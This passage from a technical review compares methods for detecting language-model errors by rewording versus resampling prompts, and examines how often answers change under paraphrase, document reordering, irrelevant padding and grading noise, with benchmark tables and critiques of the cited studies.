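MetaQA also depends on the model writing real opposites, which it sometimes failed to do. One of its "opposites" of the brain claim was that people typically leave 90% of their brains unused, which is the same claim. When the original answer is right, a failed opposite like this is also true, so a model that correctly accepts it makes the right answer look more likely to be wrong. Models also have trouble judging negated sentences. Hasan and colleagues found that rewording a negation without changing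 the question's meaning could change accuracy by up to 64 percentage points.

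## Comparisons at an equal number of model calls

The early tests of SAC3 and SPUQ changed the temperature or the number of calls along with the wording, so it is hard to tell how much the wording contributed. More answers improve detection even when the wording stays fixed. When Cox and colleagues put a single wording of each trivia question to GPT-3.5, AUROC rose from 79.0% with six answers to 83.5% with twelve. A rewording method that collects twice as many answers could therefore score more than four points higher even if the rewording contributed nothing. A fair comparison gives both methods the same number of calls, with one collecting several answers to a single wording and the other collecting one answer to each of several wordings.

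### Splitting six or twelve answers

Cox and colleagues took the first 1,000 questions from both TriviaQA (quiz questions) and Natural Questions (real search queries). They collected either six or twelve answers per question at temperature 1 and split them across paraphrases in different ways. They ran each design five times, and the standard deviation between runs was 0.5 to 2.2 points. The table gives the AUROC of their total-spread score for GPT-3.5.

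| Total answers | Wordings | Answers per wording | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 6 | 79.0% | 66.8% |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 82.9% | 68.2% |
| 6 | 3 | 2 | 84.3% | 68.9% |
| 6 | 6 | 1 | 84.9% | 69.6% |
| 12 | 1 | 12 | 83.5% | 69.2% |
| 12 | 2 | 6 | 85.0% | 70.2% |
| 12 | 3 | 4 | 86.4% | 70.8% |
| 12 | 4 | 3 | 87.4% | 71.1% |
| 12 | 6 | 2 | 86.4% | 72.0% |

Spreading six answers over six wordings instead of one added 5.9 points on TriviaQA and 2.8 on Natural Questions. Going from one wording to two produced two-thirds of the gain on TriviaQA and half of the gain on Natural Questions. On both datasets, one answer to each of six wordings did at least as well as twelve answers to a single wording.

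The gain from rewording isn't limited to the paper's own score. With six answers, semantic entropy's performance rose from 75.6% to 80.3% on TriviaQA and from 60.2% to 62.0% on Natural Questions. But the choice of score can matter more than rewording. On Natural Questions, plain entropy, which treats "USA" and "The United States" as different answers, stayed near 54% however the answers were split across wordings. Replacing it with the total-spread score added 12 points with a single wording, about four times as much as rewording added.

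In a separate test with six answers per question, paraphrasing improved AUROC more than dummy tokens or altered system messages did. Accuracy did not fall, so the gain probably did not come from garbled questions causing errors that were easy to flag, a concern with the voting method of Yang, Chen and Pitas. Raising the temperature also improved AUROC but lowered accuracy.

The baseline in that test repeated a randomly chosen paraphrase instead of the original question. This treats both methods alike, but a user who resamples would repeat their own wording. If paraphrases are slightly worse questions than the originals, the baseline underestimates how well resampling works.

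### A chat model gained and its base model did not

Cox and colleagues repeated the twelve-answer test on the base version of Llama 2 7B, which has only learned to continue text, and on the chat version, which was trained further on human ratings of its answers. Using six wordings instead of one raised the chat model's AUROC from 79.2% to 83.6% on TriviaQA and from 68.1% to 73.1% on Natural Questions. The base model's AUROC barely changed, going from 87.5% to 88.1% on TriviaQA and from 77.8% to 77.9% on Natural Questions.

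Their explanation is that the base model learned to link a question's meaning to its answer, and that the later training made the model overfit to particular wordings. They support this with their prompt sensitivity ratio, the share of the spread that comes from wording. With two wordings and six answers per wording, the ratio on TriviaQA was 38.0% for the chat model and 34.0% for the base model. On Natural Questions, it was 32.1% for the chat model and 25.5% for the base model.

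These ratios are weak evidence. A model that ignores wording should score about 16.7% in this design, so the base model was also sensitive to wording. Yet rewording did not help detect its errors.

The ratio also equals 50% whenever all the answers to a question are identical. Training on human ratings tends to concentrate a model's probabilities on fewer answers, so the chat model probably gave identical answers to more questions. If the published figures average the ratio over questions, this alone would raise the chat model's figure. Consistent with this, the gap between the models shrinks to roughly one point with six wordings and two answers each, where a model unaffected by wording would also score about 50%.

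A simpler explanation is that the chat model's answers varied too little at a temperature of 0.6. Resampling would then reveal little, and any extra source of variation would help. Sampling the chat model at a higher temperature would test this, but the paper reports results at a range of temperatures only for GPT-3.5.

### Inv-Entropy and the effect of temperature

*Inv-Entropy* (Song, Ji and colleagues, 2025) combines rewording and resampling in one score. The score measures how varied the wordings are that could have led to a given answer, whereas most methods measure how varied the answers are to a given question.

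1. ChatGPT writes nine paraphrases, which makes ten wordings with the original.
2. The model under test answers each wording five times.
3. A similarity measure compares every pair of wordings. Dividing each row of the resulting table by its sum turns the similarities into probabilities of stepping from one wording to another. Call this table Pₓ.
4. The method picks one of the five answers for each wording at random and builds the same kind of table for those ten answers. Call it P_y.
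5. Multiplying the tables gives P_yPₓ. Each entry is the chance of getting from answer j to wording i by first stepping to a similar answer and then to a similar wording.
6. The score is the sum of −p log p over the ten entries on the diagonal, where p is the chance of ending at the wording that produced the starting answer.
7. The method repeats steps 4 to 6 with 30 random draws of answers and averages the scores.

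For example, suppose every pair of different wordings has a similarity of 0.9. If all ten answers are identical, each diagonal entry is 0.1 and the score is 2.30, using natural logarithms. If the answers have nothing in common, each diagonal entry is 1/9.1, or about 0.11, and the score rises to 2.43. If the similarity between wordings were 0.5 instead, the score would rise from 2.30 to 3.10. The score therefore changes little when the wordings are near copies of each other, even if the answers differ completely.

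This may be why larger changes in wording improved the results. Song and colleagues also wrote a program that replaces, deletes and recombines keywords over many rounds, and it gave a higher AUROC than ChatGPT's paraphrases. But the program often changes what the question means. In a question about a golfer who won the British and US Opens, it changed "golfer" to "driver" in some versions and "medalist" in others. The method gives dissimilar wordings less weight but doesn't filter out those that change the meaning.

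The paper justifies perturbation with a theorem about a simplified model that takes a list of numbers and returns a single number. Let f* be the true function and f̂ the model's approximation. Add small random changes, with variance σ², that leave the true output the same to a first approximation. Then

Var(f̂) / σ² ≈ ‖∇f̂‖² × sin² θ

where ∇f̂ is the gradient of the model's output and θ is the angle between that gradient and the true one. If the output varies, the model is responding to something that doesn't affect the truth. The converse fails, however. A model whose output is always 5 too high has exactly the right gradient, so its output doesn't vary and the error remains hidden. This is the numerical counterpart of a persistent error.

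Inv-Entropy had the highest AUROC on all five of the paper's question sets with GPT-3.5, but it used 50 answers per question. A reduced version that uses each wording once needs ten answers. This version beat the best competing score only on TriviaQA (74.3% against 73.4%) and trailed by 0.1 to 4.4 points on the other sets. The full method's score also depends on the similarity measure. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, it scored 78.0% with one measure and 63.4% with another, while the best competing score was 64.8%.

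Temperature had an even larger effect. The next table compares Inv-Entropy with the best of four scores based on resampling: semantic entropy, word overlap, and two that measure how much the answers support one another. SciQ is a set of science questions.

| Question set | Temperature | Semantic entropy | Best of four resampling scores | Inv-Entropy | Lead over the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
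| TriviaQA | 0.3 | 57.9% | 73.4% | 87.0% | 13.6 |
| TriviaQA | 0.7 | 67.9% | 71.5% | 79.5% | 8.0 |
| TriviaQA | 1.0 | 70.0% | 79.4% | 82.7% | 3.3 |
| TriviaQA | 1.4 | 73.2% | 81.7% | 81.0% | −0.7 |
| SciQ | 0.3 | 54.8% | 56.9% | 76.7% | 19.8 |
| SciQ | 0.7 | 67.9% | 74.0% | 80.0% | 6.0 |
| SciQ | 1.0 | 69.9% | 73.0% | 75.4% | 2.4 |
| SciQ | 1.4 | 77.3% | 81.6% | 79.5% | −2.1 |

Inv-Entropy's lead shrinks with each increase in temperature and is gone by 1.4. At a low temperature, resampling mostly gives the same answer, whereas different wordings still produce different answers. At a higher temperature, resampling alone produces enough variation. Each figure has a standard deviation of about 4 to 7 points, so the small leads and deficits could be due to chance, but the trend is the same on both sets.

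Two details make the paper's main comparison hard to trust. Its TriviaQA figures for the competing scores are identical to those for temperature 0.3, where resampling is weakest. Kernel language entropy, another competing score, had an AUROC of only 15.5% on TriviaQA at temperature 1.4. An AUROC that far below 50% means the score ranks answers well but in reverse order, which suggests a sign error. Reversing the score would raise its AUROC to 84.5%, higher than Inv-Entropy's. However, a different score that Song and colleagues calculated from the answers to reworded prompts reached 84.6%.

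### An independent test on newer models

The benchmark by Wang and Zhang is better evidence because they were not testing a method of their own and used newer models. They compared 24 methods on Qwen3 4B, Qwen3 30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini. The models reasoned step by step before answering. Eleven of the methods score the variation among several answers. In the benchmark, nine of these used five answers to the original question, sampled at temperature 1. The other two, SPUQ and Inv-Entropy, used answers to the original question and to four rewrites of it.

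All eleven scores were computed for the same answers, which the models had given at a temperature of 0.1. This avoids a problem in several earlier studies, which applied the methods they compared to different answers. The tests used 500 questions each from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and CoQA (questions in a conversation about a passage).

The tables below compare the two rewording methods with semantic entropy and three graph-based scores. The graph-based scores treat the sampled answers as points in a network, with stronger links between answers that entail each other. The degree score is one minus the average link strength. The eigenvalue score roughly counts the separate groups of answers, and the eccentricity score measures how far the answers are from their center. The first table shows AUROC, where higher is better.

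| Set and model | Semantic entropy | Eigenvalue | Eccentricity | Degree | SPUQ | Inv-Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Qwen3 4B | 81.0% | 80.8% | 80.9% | 83.7% | 83.6% | 79.7% |
| TriviaQA, Qwen3 30B | 82.4% | 82.7% | 81.3% | 83.7% | 84.5% | 84.2% |
| TriviaQA, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 72.8% | 75.1% | 72.1% | 71.9% | 74.7% | 78.2% |
| TriviaQA, GPT-5-mini | 70.8% | 76.4% | 73.2% | 74.0% | 78.6% | 77.4% |
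| HotpotQA, Qwen3 4B | 76.1% | 76.4% | 77.4% | 78.0% | 76.2% | 71.1% |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3 30B | 79.9% | 79.9% | 80.2% | 81.2% | 80.2% | 78.9% |
| HotpotQA, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.6% | 81.9% | 80.3% | 82.7% | 81.2% | 76.9% |
| HotpotQA, GPT-5-mini | 74.9% | 77.8% | 75.8% | 78.0% | 80.7% | 78.2% |
| CoQA, Qwen3 4B | 73.6% | 76.6% | 76.3% | 77.8% | 70.5% | 66.4% |
| CoQA, Qwen3 30B | 71.3% | 72.7% | 75.0% | 74.1% | 72.8% | 71.6% |
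| CoQA, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.2% | 81.3% | 80.3% | 81.4% | 76.5% | 72.7% |
| CoQA, GPT-5-mini | 69.3% | 69.6% | 73.0% | 71.7% | 71.6% | 71.7% |
| Average | 76.1% | 77.6% | 77.2% | 78.2% | 77.6% | 75.6% |

SelfCheckGPT, which only resamples, has the highest average of the eleven methods, at 78.3%. SPUQ and Inv-Entropy, which reword the prompt, rank sixth and last. The averages are close together, but the rankings of the two rewording methods differ greatly between question sets. Averaged over the four models, SPUQ (80.3%) and Inv-Entropy (79.9%) are the two best methods on TriviaQA and the two worst on CoQA (72.8% and 70.6%). They are also the two best with GPT-5-mini when averaged over the three sets.

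CoQA may be a poor fit for rewording because its questions depend on the conversation. A question such as "What did she do next?" makes sense only after the earlier turns, so a rewrite can easily change what it refers to. Rewording the question also leaves most of the prompt unchanged, since most of it is the passage and earlier turns. A human check of the rewrites could show whether changes in meaning explain the result, but the benchmark did not include one.

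The strong result with GPT-5-mini is harder to explain and may be partly due to chance. The model got about 58 of its 500 TriviaQA answers wrong, so a single AUROC on this set has a standard error of roughly 3 to 4 points.

The second table shows ECE, where lower is better.

| Set and model | Semantic entropy | Eigenvalue | Eccentricity | Degree | SPUQ | Inv-Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
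| TriviaQA, Qwen3 4B | 20.9% | 26.8% | 15.5% | 15.1% | 20.6% | 8.9% |
| TriviaQA, Qwen3 30B | 8.5% | 12.9% | 8.5% | 8.6% | 10.0% | 8.8% |
| TriviaQA, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.2% | 7.7% | 9.4% | 6.1% | 5.6% | 8.3% |
| TriviaQA, GPT-5-mini | 13.9% | 8.7% | 16.5% | 9.5% | 5.6% | 8.9% |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3 4B | 32.6% | 40.4% | 26.4% | 28.8% | 34.1% | 22.5% |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3 30B | 20.5% | 29.2% | 15.4% | 19.3% | 30.7% | 13.3% |
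| HotpotQA, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 14.2% | 21.2% | 10.0% | 11.3% | 17.5% | 8.2% |
| HotpotQA, GPT-5-mini | 15.2% | 21.9% | 15.0% | 12.1% | 17.3% | 9.8% |
| CoQA, Qwen3 4B | 11.1% | 9.3% | 14.0% | 8.4% | 8.0% | 10.7% |
| CoQA, Qwen3 30B | 10.6% | 8.3% | 15.2% | 9.6% | 6.7% | 12.7% |
| CoQA, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.1% | 12.5% | 26.1% | 17.9% | 10.4% | 27.4% |
| CoQA, GPT-5-mini | 14.8% | 11.6% | 23.0% | 15.4% | 7.1% | 5.0% |
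| Average | 15.6% | 17.5% | 16.3% | 13.5% | 14.5% | 12.0% |

Inv-Entropy has the lowest average ECE of all eleven methods but the worst average AUROC, so its confidences are closest to the true accuracy on average but the least useful for deciding which answers to check. Many of the scores had to be rescaled into confidences between 0 and 1, so ECE depends partly on the rescaling. Wang and Zhang mainly use AUROC to compare these methods.

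### What the benchmark leaves open

The benchmark gave each method the same number of answers, but the methods compared those answers differently. SPUQ measures the similarity of their embeddings, while the leading resampling methods use a model trained to judge whether one text entails or contradicts another. Such a model suits the task better, because "born in 1912" and "born in 1921" have similar embeddings but contradict each other. SPUQ's middling rank could therefore reflect its similarity measure as much as its paraphrases.

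Semantic embedding uncertainty, which averages the embedding similarity of resampled answers, is a closer match for SPUQ. SPUQ beat it in all eight tests on TriviaQA and HotpotQA, by an average of 3 points, and lost all four on CoQA, also by about 3. The match is imperfect because SPUQ compares each new answer with the original one, while the other method compares the samples with one another. Still, the result suggests that rewording helps on self-contained questions. Cox and colleagues tested this more directly by applying the same score to resampled answers and answers to reworded prompts, but only on older models.

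The benchmark also ran Inv-Entropy with far fewer model calls than the paper that introduced it, using five wordings instead of ten wordings answered five times each. Inv-Entropy came last in the benchmark, which is consistent with the weaker results of the ten-answer version in the original paper.

Asking a model for its confidence can take fewer model calls than either approach. In one method, the model lists several candidate answers in a single reply and gives each a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 1. This method had an average AUROC of 77.1%, just below SPUQ's 77.6%. Combining five such replies raised the average to 82.5%, well above all eleven methods that measure only variation. The confidence methods are used to score answers they generate themselves, so comparing them with the eleven is less exact than comparing the eleven with each other.

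The highest average AUROC, about 82.6%, came from SteerConf, which also varies the prompt. It keeps the question the same but changes the instruction about how cautious the model should be when stating its confidence. Its score is the average stated confidence multiplied by the stability of that confidence and by the share of the most common answer. Changing the prompt can evidently be useful when combined with stated confidence, but the benchmark doesn't measure the contribution of the prompt changes separately. SteerConf made GPT-5-mini far too hesitant on CoQA, where the ECE was 44%.

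### Reworded and repeated mathematics problems

Rewording had a small advantage in a comparison on mathematics, although the comparison did not measure error detection. In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's inconsistency predicts how many other models get the same problem wrong. They used 500 competition problems from each of two collections, HARP and E2H-AMC. For each problem, they compared answers to seven variants with seven repeated answers to the original at temperature 0.7. The variants included reordered premises, a dialogue and a Chinese translation.

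The score for the variants was the share of the 21 possible pairs of answers that disagreed, and the score for the repeated answers was their semantic entropy. On E2H-AMC, the rank correlation with difficulty, where 1 would be a perfect match, was 0.557 for the variants and 0.508 for the repeats. On HARP, it was 0.532 for the variants and 0.509 for the repeats. The variants did better in six of the eight combinations of model and problem set. The length of a single solution, which needs no extra calls, did about as well, with correlations of 0.489 on E2H-AMC and 0.573 on HARP.

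Missing answers may account for some of the small advantage. When a model gave no usable answer to a variant, Bao and colleagues counted that as disagreeing with all the other answers, but they dropped such cases when calculating semantic entropy. In one of their examples, Qwen3 8B gave three answers of A, two of E and two that were unusable. Its inconsistency was 17/21, or 81%. Without the unusable answers, it would have been 6/10, or 60%. If hard problems produce more unusable answers, this rule favors the variants.

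Predicting difficulty is different from catching errors, as another of their examples shows. Qwen3 8B answered D to a problem whose correct answer was B, then answered B to all seven variants. The inconsistency score was zero because it compares the variants' answers only with one another. Comparing them with the original answer, as SAC3 and SPUQ do, would have given the strongest possible warning.

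### What the paraphrases cost

Tests that collect the same number of answers can use different numbers of calls, because a model usually has to write the paraphrases and may also have to check them. The table shows the number of calls for one question, excluding any separate call for the answer under test. For the test by Cox and colleagues, it includes an assumed one to six calls for writing the six paraphrases.

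| Design | Writing | Checking or comparing | Answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cox and colleagues, one wording | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Cox and colleagues, six wordings | 1 to 6 | 0 | 6 | 7 to 12 |
| Song and colleagues, ten wordings | 1 | 0 | 50 | 51 |
| Bao and colleagues, one wording | 0 | 0 to 21 | 7 | 7 to 28 |
| Bao and colleagues, seven variants | 7 | 7 | 7 | 21 |

Bao and colleagues used one call to write each variant, one to check it and one to answer it, so seven reworded answers took 21 calls. Resampling can also require extra calls. Their version of semantic entropy uses a model to judge whether two differently written answers mean the same thing, which takes up to 21 comparisons if all seven answers differ. A smaller entailment model can do this with less compute, as in the benchmark by Wang and Zhang.

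The GPT-3.5 results allow a rough comparison at an equal number of calls. If writing each paraphrase takes its own call, getting six answers to six wordings takes twelve calls, the same as getting twelve answers to one wording. The two methods then perform about equally well, with rewording reaching an AUROC of 84.9% against 83.5% on TriviaQA and 69.6% against 69.2% on Natural Questions. Writing all the paraphrases in one call reduces the total for rewording to seven calls and gives it a clear advantage. Checking each paraphrase separately would add six calls, for a total of thirteen, which is more than the original twelve.

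Calls also differ in length, and providers usually charge by the token. Bao and colleagues allowed up to 8,192 tokens for an answer, 1,024 for a variant and 8 for an equivalence check. At those limits, writing and checking the variants would add only about an eighth to the output, so rewording is relatively cheap when the model reasons at length. It is relatively expensive for trivia questions that the model answers with just a name, because the paraphrase is longer than the answer. Rewording also adds a delay, since the model can't answer the paraphrases until they are written, while repeated calls with the original question can all run at once.

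## How often answers change when nothing relevant has changed

Stress tests change one thing about a prompt, such as its wording, and count how many answers change. The count means little by itself, because a model can also answer differently when it gets the same prompt twice. The rate at which this happens is called the noise floor, and only changes in excess of that rate can be attributed to the perturbation.

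### Rewording

In a July 2026 paper, Faghih and colleagues gave 13 models the questions from four sets and the paraphrases that had passed their filter, all at temperature 0. They graded factual answers as right, wrong or not attempted, and mathematics answers as right or wrong. The table shows the results for GPT-4.1. "Majority differs" is the share of questions where the most common grade among the paraphrases differed from the original answer's grade. "Mixed grades" is the share where the paraphrases received at least two different grades.

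| Question set | Right, original wording | Right, average paraphrase | Majority differs | Mixed grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 38.3% | 37.4% | 13.9% | 39% |
| TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 73.7% | 9.1% | 30% |
| GSM8K | 94.0% | 89.7% | 3.1% | 27% |
| MATH-500 | 94.4% | 90.5% | 4.9% | 10% |

The last column combines the paper's separate figures for questions that GPT-4.1 got right and wrong in the original wording. The paper's summary table gives lower figures, such as 15% for GSM8K, but these don't fit its other results. Most paraphrases led to the right answer on 93.6% of the GSM8K problems, but all of them did on only 70.0%, so more than a fifth of the problems must have had both right and wrong answers.

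Average accuracy can hide these changes completely. On TruthfulQA, Qwen3 1.7B got 16.9% of the 385 questions right in the original wording and the same share right by majority grade across paraphrases. But the two grades differed on 89 questions. The model lost 22 right answers, gained 22 others, and switched between a wrong answer and no answer on the remaining 45.

The mixed-grades column exaggerates the effect of wording because one odd result among about eight paraphrases is enough for a question to count as mixed. People judged that 7.6% of the GSM8K paraphrases in this paper changed the question, which could in principle explain all of the mixed grades on that set. The majority count is more reliable because a single bad paraphrase rarely changes it.

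When Faghih and colleagues reran arithmetic prompts at temperature 0 for their October paper, only about 1% to 2% of individual results changed. But each problem had about seven wordings, so the number of wordings answered correctly changed for 5.5% to 11.6% of the problems. A per-problem measure that can change because of a single wording therefore has a much higher noise floor than a count of individual answers.

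The October paper also directly compares rewording with repetition. Four models answered about 400 questions from SimpleQA, TruthfulQA and GSM8K in seven wordings each, five times per wording, at a temperature of 0.7. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set, two answers to different wordings were more likely to differ in correctness than two answers to the same wording. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B on SimpleQA, which got only about 1% of the questions right, so its correctness could vary little.

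For Qwen3 8B on TruthfulQA, exactly one of two answers was right 17.2% of the time when the wordings differed and 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same. If two independent answers are each right with probability p, the chance that exactly one is right is 2p(1 − p), which is twice the variance. By the law of total variance, repetition therefore accounts for 6.6/17.2, or 38%, of the variance in correctness, and wording for the other 62%.

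At temperature 0, repeated answers differed in correctness in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases, while answers to different wordings differed in up to 16.4%. This comparison is less exact, because the repeats came from a separate sample of questions and a length limit on the arithmetic answers may have caused some of the differences.

Asking a model a question once in each of five wordings, instead of five times in the same wording, raised the chance that at least one answer was right by 1.1 to 9.7 percentage points. It also lowered the chance that all five were right by 0.5 to 11.3 points.

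Reasoning before answering reduces the effect of wording on some questions but not all. In the July paper, turning on Qwen3 8B's reasoning mode cut the "majority differs" rate from 4.8% to 2.8% on GSM8K and from 15.7% to 8.0% on TruthfulQA, but raised it from 16.3% to 20.2% on SimpleQA. Reasoning may help a model work through a problem more reliably, but it can't supply an obscure fact that the model never learned. In the October paper, reasoning lowered MMLU accuracy by an average of 3 points across six sizes of Qwen3, and lowered the share of questions answered correctly in every wording by an average of 11 points.

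The best models of late 2026 also score lower when they have to be right every time. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on questions that are easy for people. The five best answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants. The drop alone doesn't show that the variants caused errors, because a model that makes random errors 3% of the time would get five tries in a row right 86% of the time (0.97⁵) even if the wording never changed.

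### Reordering

Chen, Chi and colleagues found in *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2024) that the order of a problem's premises can affect whether a model solves it. The order of documents also matters in retrieval-augmented generation, where a search program finds documents and a model answers from them. In *Stable-RAG*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models the top five documents for each question, which can be arranged in 120 orders without changing the information.

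They also fixed the position of the document that contained the answer and reordered the other four. Reordering led Llama 3 8B to a wrong answer in 50.8% of 1,000 sampled cases when that document was first, and in 85.5% when it was fourth. These figures are much higher than the flip rates for rewording, but they may include questions that the model gets wrong in every order. Shuffling the documents changed average accuracy far less, lowering it on Natural Questions by 0.9 to 5.7 points across seven modified versions of the system.

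To find out how order affects the model internally, Zhang and colleagues grouped its hidden states as follows.

1. They run the model on all 120 orders and record the last token's hidden state in the final layer, just before the model starts its answer.
2. They compare every pair of hidden states. The similarity is exp(−(1 − cos)/σ), where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two states and σ controls how quickly similarity falls as the angle grows.
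3. They treat the states as points in a network, with these similarities as the strengths of the links. Spectral clustering then divides the network into groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them.
4. In each group, they have the model write out the answer from the state nearest the center, and use this as the answer for the whole group.

The groups matched the model's actual answers fairly well. On 10,000 questions, the F1 score was 83.9% for Llama 3 8B and 87.6% for Qwen3 8B. Using the eighth layer instead of the last one lowered the scores to 69.3% and 77.9%. The different orders therefore lead to internal states that grow more distinct as the model processes the prompt, and by the last layer these states largely predict the answer.

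Zhang and colleagues used the groups to train the models. On questions that a model got right in some orders and wrong in others, they trained it to prefer its most common right answer. They also trained it on questions that it got wrong in every order. Together, the two kinds of training raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on Natural Questions from 40.8% to 48.1%. The training requires known correct answers, so Zhang and colleagues treat sensitivity to order as a weakness to fix and do not test it as a way to detect errors. The number of groups also could not serve as an error score without changes, because the formula always produces at least two groups, even if all 120 answers agree.

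Some of the changes may be random here too. The researchers used a temperature of 0.01 and attributed the remaining variation mainly to document order. But if 1% of answers changed at random, and the changes were independent, testing all 24 orders of four documents would produce at least one change on 21% of questions. Running one order 24 times would give the right baseline.

### Irrelevant text

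In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023), Shi, Chen and colleagues found that adding irrelevant sentences to arithmetic problems sharply reduced accuracy. Newer models look much steadier on average. In *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026), Zhang, Koyejo and Yang put about 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front of questions, and GPT-5.5's accuracy changed by less than one percentage point on each of four question sets.

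They then looked at each question separately. They asked it 20 times without padding and 20 times with padding, using ten different paddings twice each, at a temperature of 1. Let Δᵢ be the share of right answers to question i with padding minus the share without it. The average change in accuracy is the mean of Δᵢ over N questions, while instability ignores the direction of each change:

instability = (|Δ₁| + … + |Δ_N|) / N

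Suppose padding lowers the share of right answers from 90% to 50% on one question and raises it from 30% to 70% on another. Average accuracy stays at 60%, but instability is 40 points because accuracy on each question changes by that much.

Since absolute values can't be negative, random variation creates some instability even if padding has no effect. To estimate this noise floor, the researchers simulated 1,000 experiments in which they drew both the "padded" and "unpadded" answers from the real unpadded ones. The table gives their results in percentage points for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The last column is the average fall in accuracy for the tenth of questions where accuracy fell most, minus the noise floor for that measure.

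| Model | Change in average accuracy | Instability | Noise floor | Fall in the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.3 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 | 6.7 | 2.1 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0 | 6.5 | 2.2 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.2 | 8.1 | 3.3 | 15.9 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −3.6 | 10.2 | 1.8 | 47.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +2.3 | 7.5 | 1.6 | 17.6 |

Nearly half of GPT-5.5's instability was noise. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-OSS 120B had an instability of 6.6 points and a noise floor of 5.3, so padding had little measurable effect. Mistral Large 3's instability was far above the noise floor.

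Subtracting the floor probably removes too much for questions with a large real change. If padding truly lowers a question's share of right answers by 40 points, noise is as likely to shrink the measured fall as to enlarge it, so noise adds almost nothing to the average fall. In a second analysis, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang picked the worst tenth using half the answers and measured the fall on the other half. GPT-5.4's fall was 29.0 points instead of 26.2, so the result does not depend on the subtraction.

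Padding changed the answers to different questions in different models. When the researchers split a model's answers in half, the changes in the two halves had an average correlation of 0.73 on MMLU-Pro, so the changes were largely repeatable. Between models, the average correlation was 0.00, so a question that padding disrupted for one model was no more likely than other questions to be disrupted for a second model.

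The changes also depend on the kind and length of the padding. GPT-5.4 was unstable with random web pages, random tokens, and earlier questions and answers too, but on MMLU-Pro the average correlation between the effects of different kinds of padding was 0.37. Even ten tokens had an effect, but the correlation between the effects of 10 and 10,000 tokens was 0.08. A tester who tries one kind of padding at one length would miss many of the questions that a different kind or length would disrupt.

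Some padding effects disappear if the model works through the problem first. When the researchers told GPT-4.1 to reason step by step, instability above the noise floor fell from 4.3 to 1.3 points on MMLU-Pro, but only from 3.1 to 1.7 on SimpleQA. This fits the mistakes they found in GPT-5.4. On the questions that padding made much harder, 62% of the new mistakes on MMLU-Pro were calculation errors, while 96% of those on SimpleQA were factual errors.

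Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, looked inside smaller open models to see how irrelevant text weakens a right answer. They measured how adding a sentence before "The capital of Germany is" changes the logit of "Berlin", its score before the model converts scores to probabilities.

| Sentence placed first | Change in the score for "Berlin" |
|---|---|
| "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | +4.8 |
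| "The capital of France is Paris." | +1.8 |
| "Computers are useful." | −1.1 |
| "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −2.6 |

The sentence about Munich mentions a rival answer, so a lower score for "Berlin" is unsurprising. But the sentence about computers also lowers the score, by 1.1, without mentioning a rival. If the other scores stay the same, that drop cuts the odds of "Berlin" to about a third.

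Kukreja and colleagues traced part of this loss to a small set of attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. Each head divides a fixed total of attention among the earlier tokens, so attention to the irrelevant sentence leaves less for the question. Most of the loss came from weaker contributions from the question. The heads also copied material related to computers, but this barely lowered the right answer's score directly.

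Blocking these heads' view of the irrelevant text returns their attention to the question. If a head had given 40% of its attention to that text, its other contributions grow by a factor of 1/0.6, or about 1.7. Blocking about ten heads, roughly 1% of the total, recovered 57% of the lost accuracy on average across four tasks. Blocking adds no knowledge, so the models could evidently answer many of the questions that the irrelevant text made them get wrong. When padding changes an answer, it may therefore be interfering with a sound one. The study doesn't explain why padding also improves some answers, and it treats distraction as a weakness rather than a way to find errors.

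### Changes caused by the scoring

Some apparent changes in answers come from the grading. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that rigid answer matching creates much of the prompt sensitivity that researchers report. In an example from *Stable-RAG*, a model asked when the Cat and Mouse Act was introduced answered "1913" before training and "introduced in April 1913" afterward. Exact matching would count this as a change. Zhang and colleagues instead checked whether the correct answer appeared anywhere in the reply, which handles this case but would also accept "not 1913".

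A language model can judge meaning better than a matching program, but *JudgeSense* (2026) reports that model judges are also sensitive to wording. Even rare grading mistakes add up when a question has many paraphrases. If a judge misgrades 2% of answers at random, a model that gives the same right answer to nine wordings of each question will appear inconsistent on 17% of questions (1 − 0.98⁹).

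In their July paper, Faghih and colleagues reduced this risk by using four judges and the same judging prompt for every paraphrase. They accepted a grade only if at least three judges agreed, including both OpenAI models on the panel. This rule probably explains why GPT-4.1's TruthfulQA results cover only 405 of the 511 questions. Dropping disputed answers removes grading noise, but it may also remove the questions on which models are least stable.

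The October comparison answers the objection better because the same graders scored answers to both the repeated and the reworded prompts. Random grading mistakes raise both rates, so they can't easily explain why rewording caused more disagreement. A rewording could still change an answer's style and lead a judge to misgrade it. But all four models also disagreed more after rewording on GSM8K, where a program compared the final numbers and treated equivalent forms as equal. Scoring errors can inflate flip rates, but they are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

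### Whether a flip points to an error

The July paper gives enough detail to check whether GPT-4.1's wrong answers flip more often than its right ones, which must be true for flips to help detect errors. The table counts the questions where the original answer was right but the answers to most paraphrases were not, or the reverse. For the factual sets, "not right" includes declining to answer.

| Question set | Original right, majority not | Original not right, majority right | Originals not right among these changes | Originals not right overall |
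|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 17 of 912 | 13 of 58 | 43% | 6% |
| TruthfulQA | 18 of 309 | 13 of 96 | 42% | 24% |
| SimpleQA | 45 of 398 | 46 of 642 | 51% | 62% |

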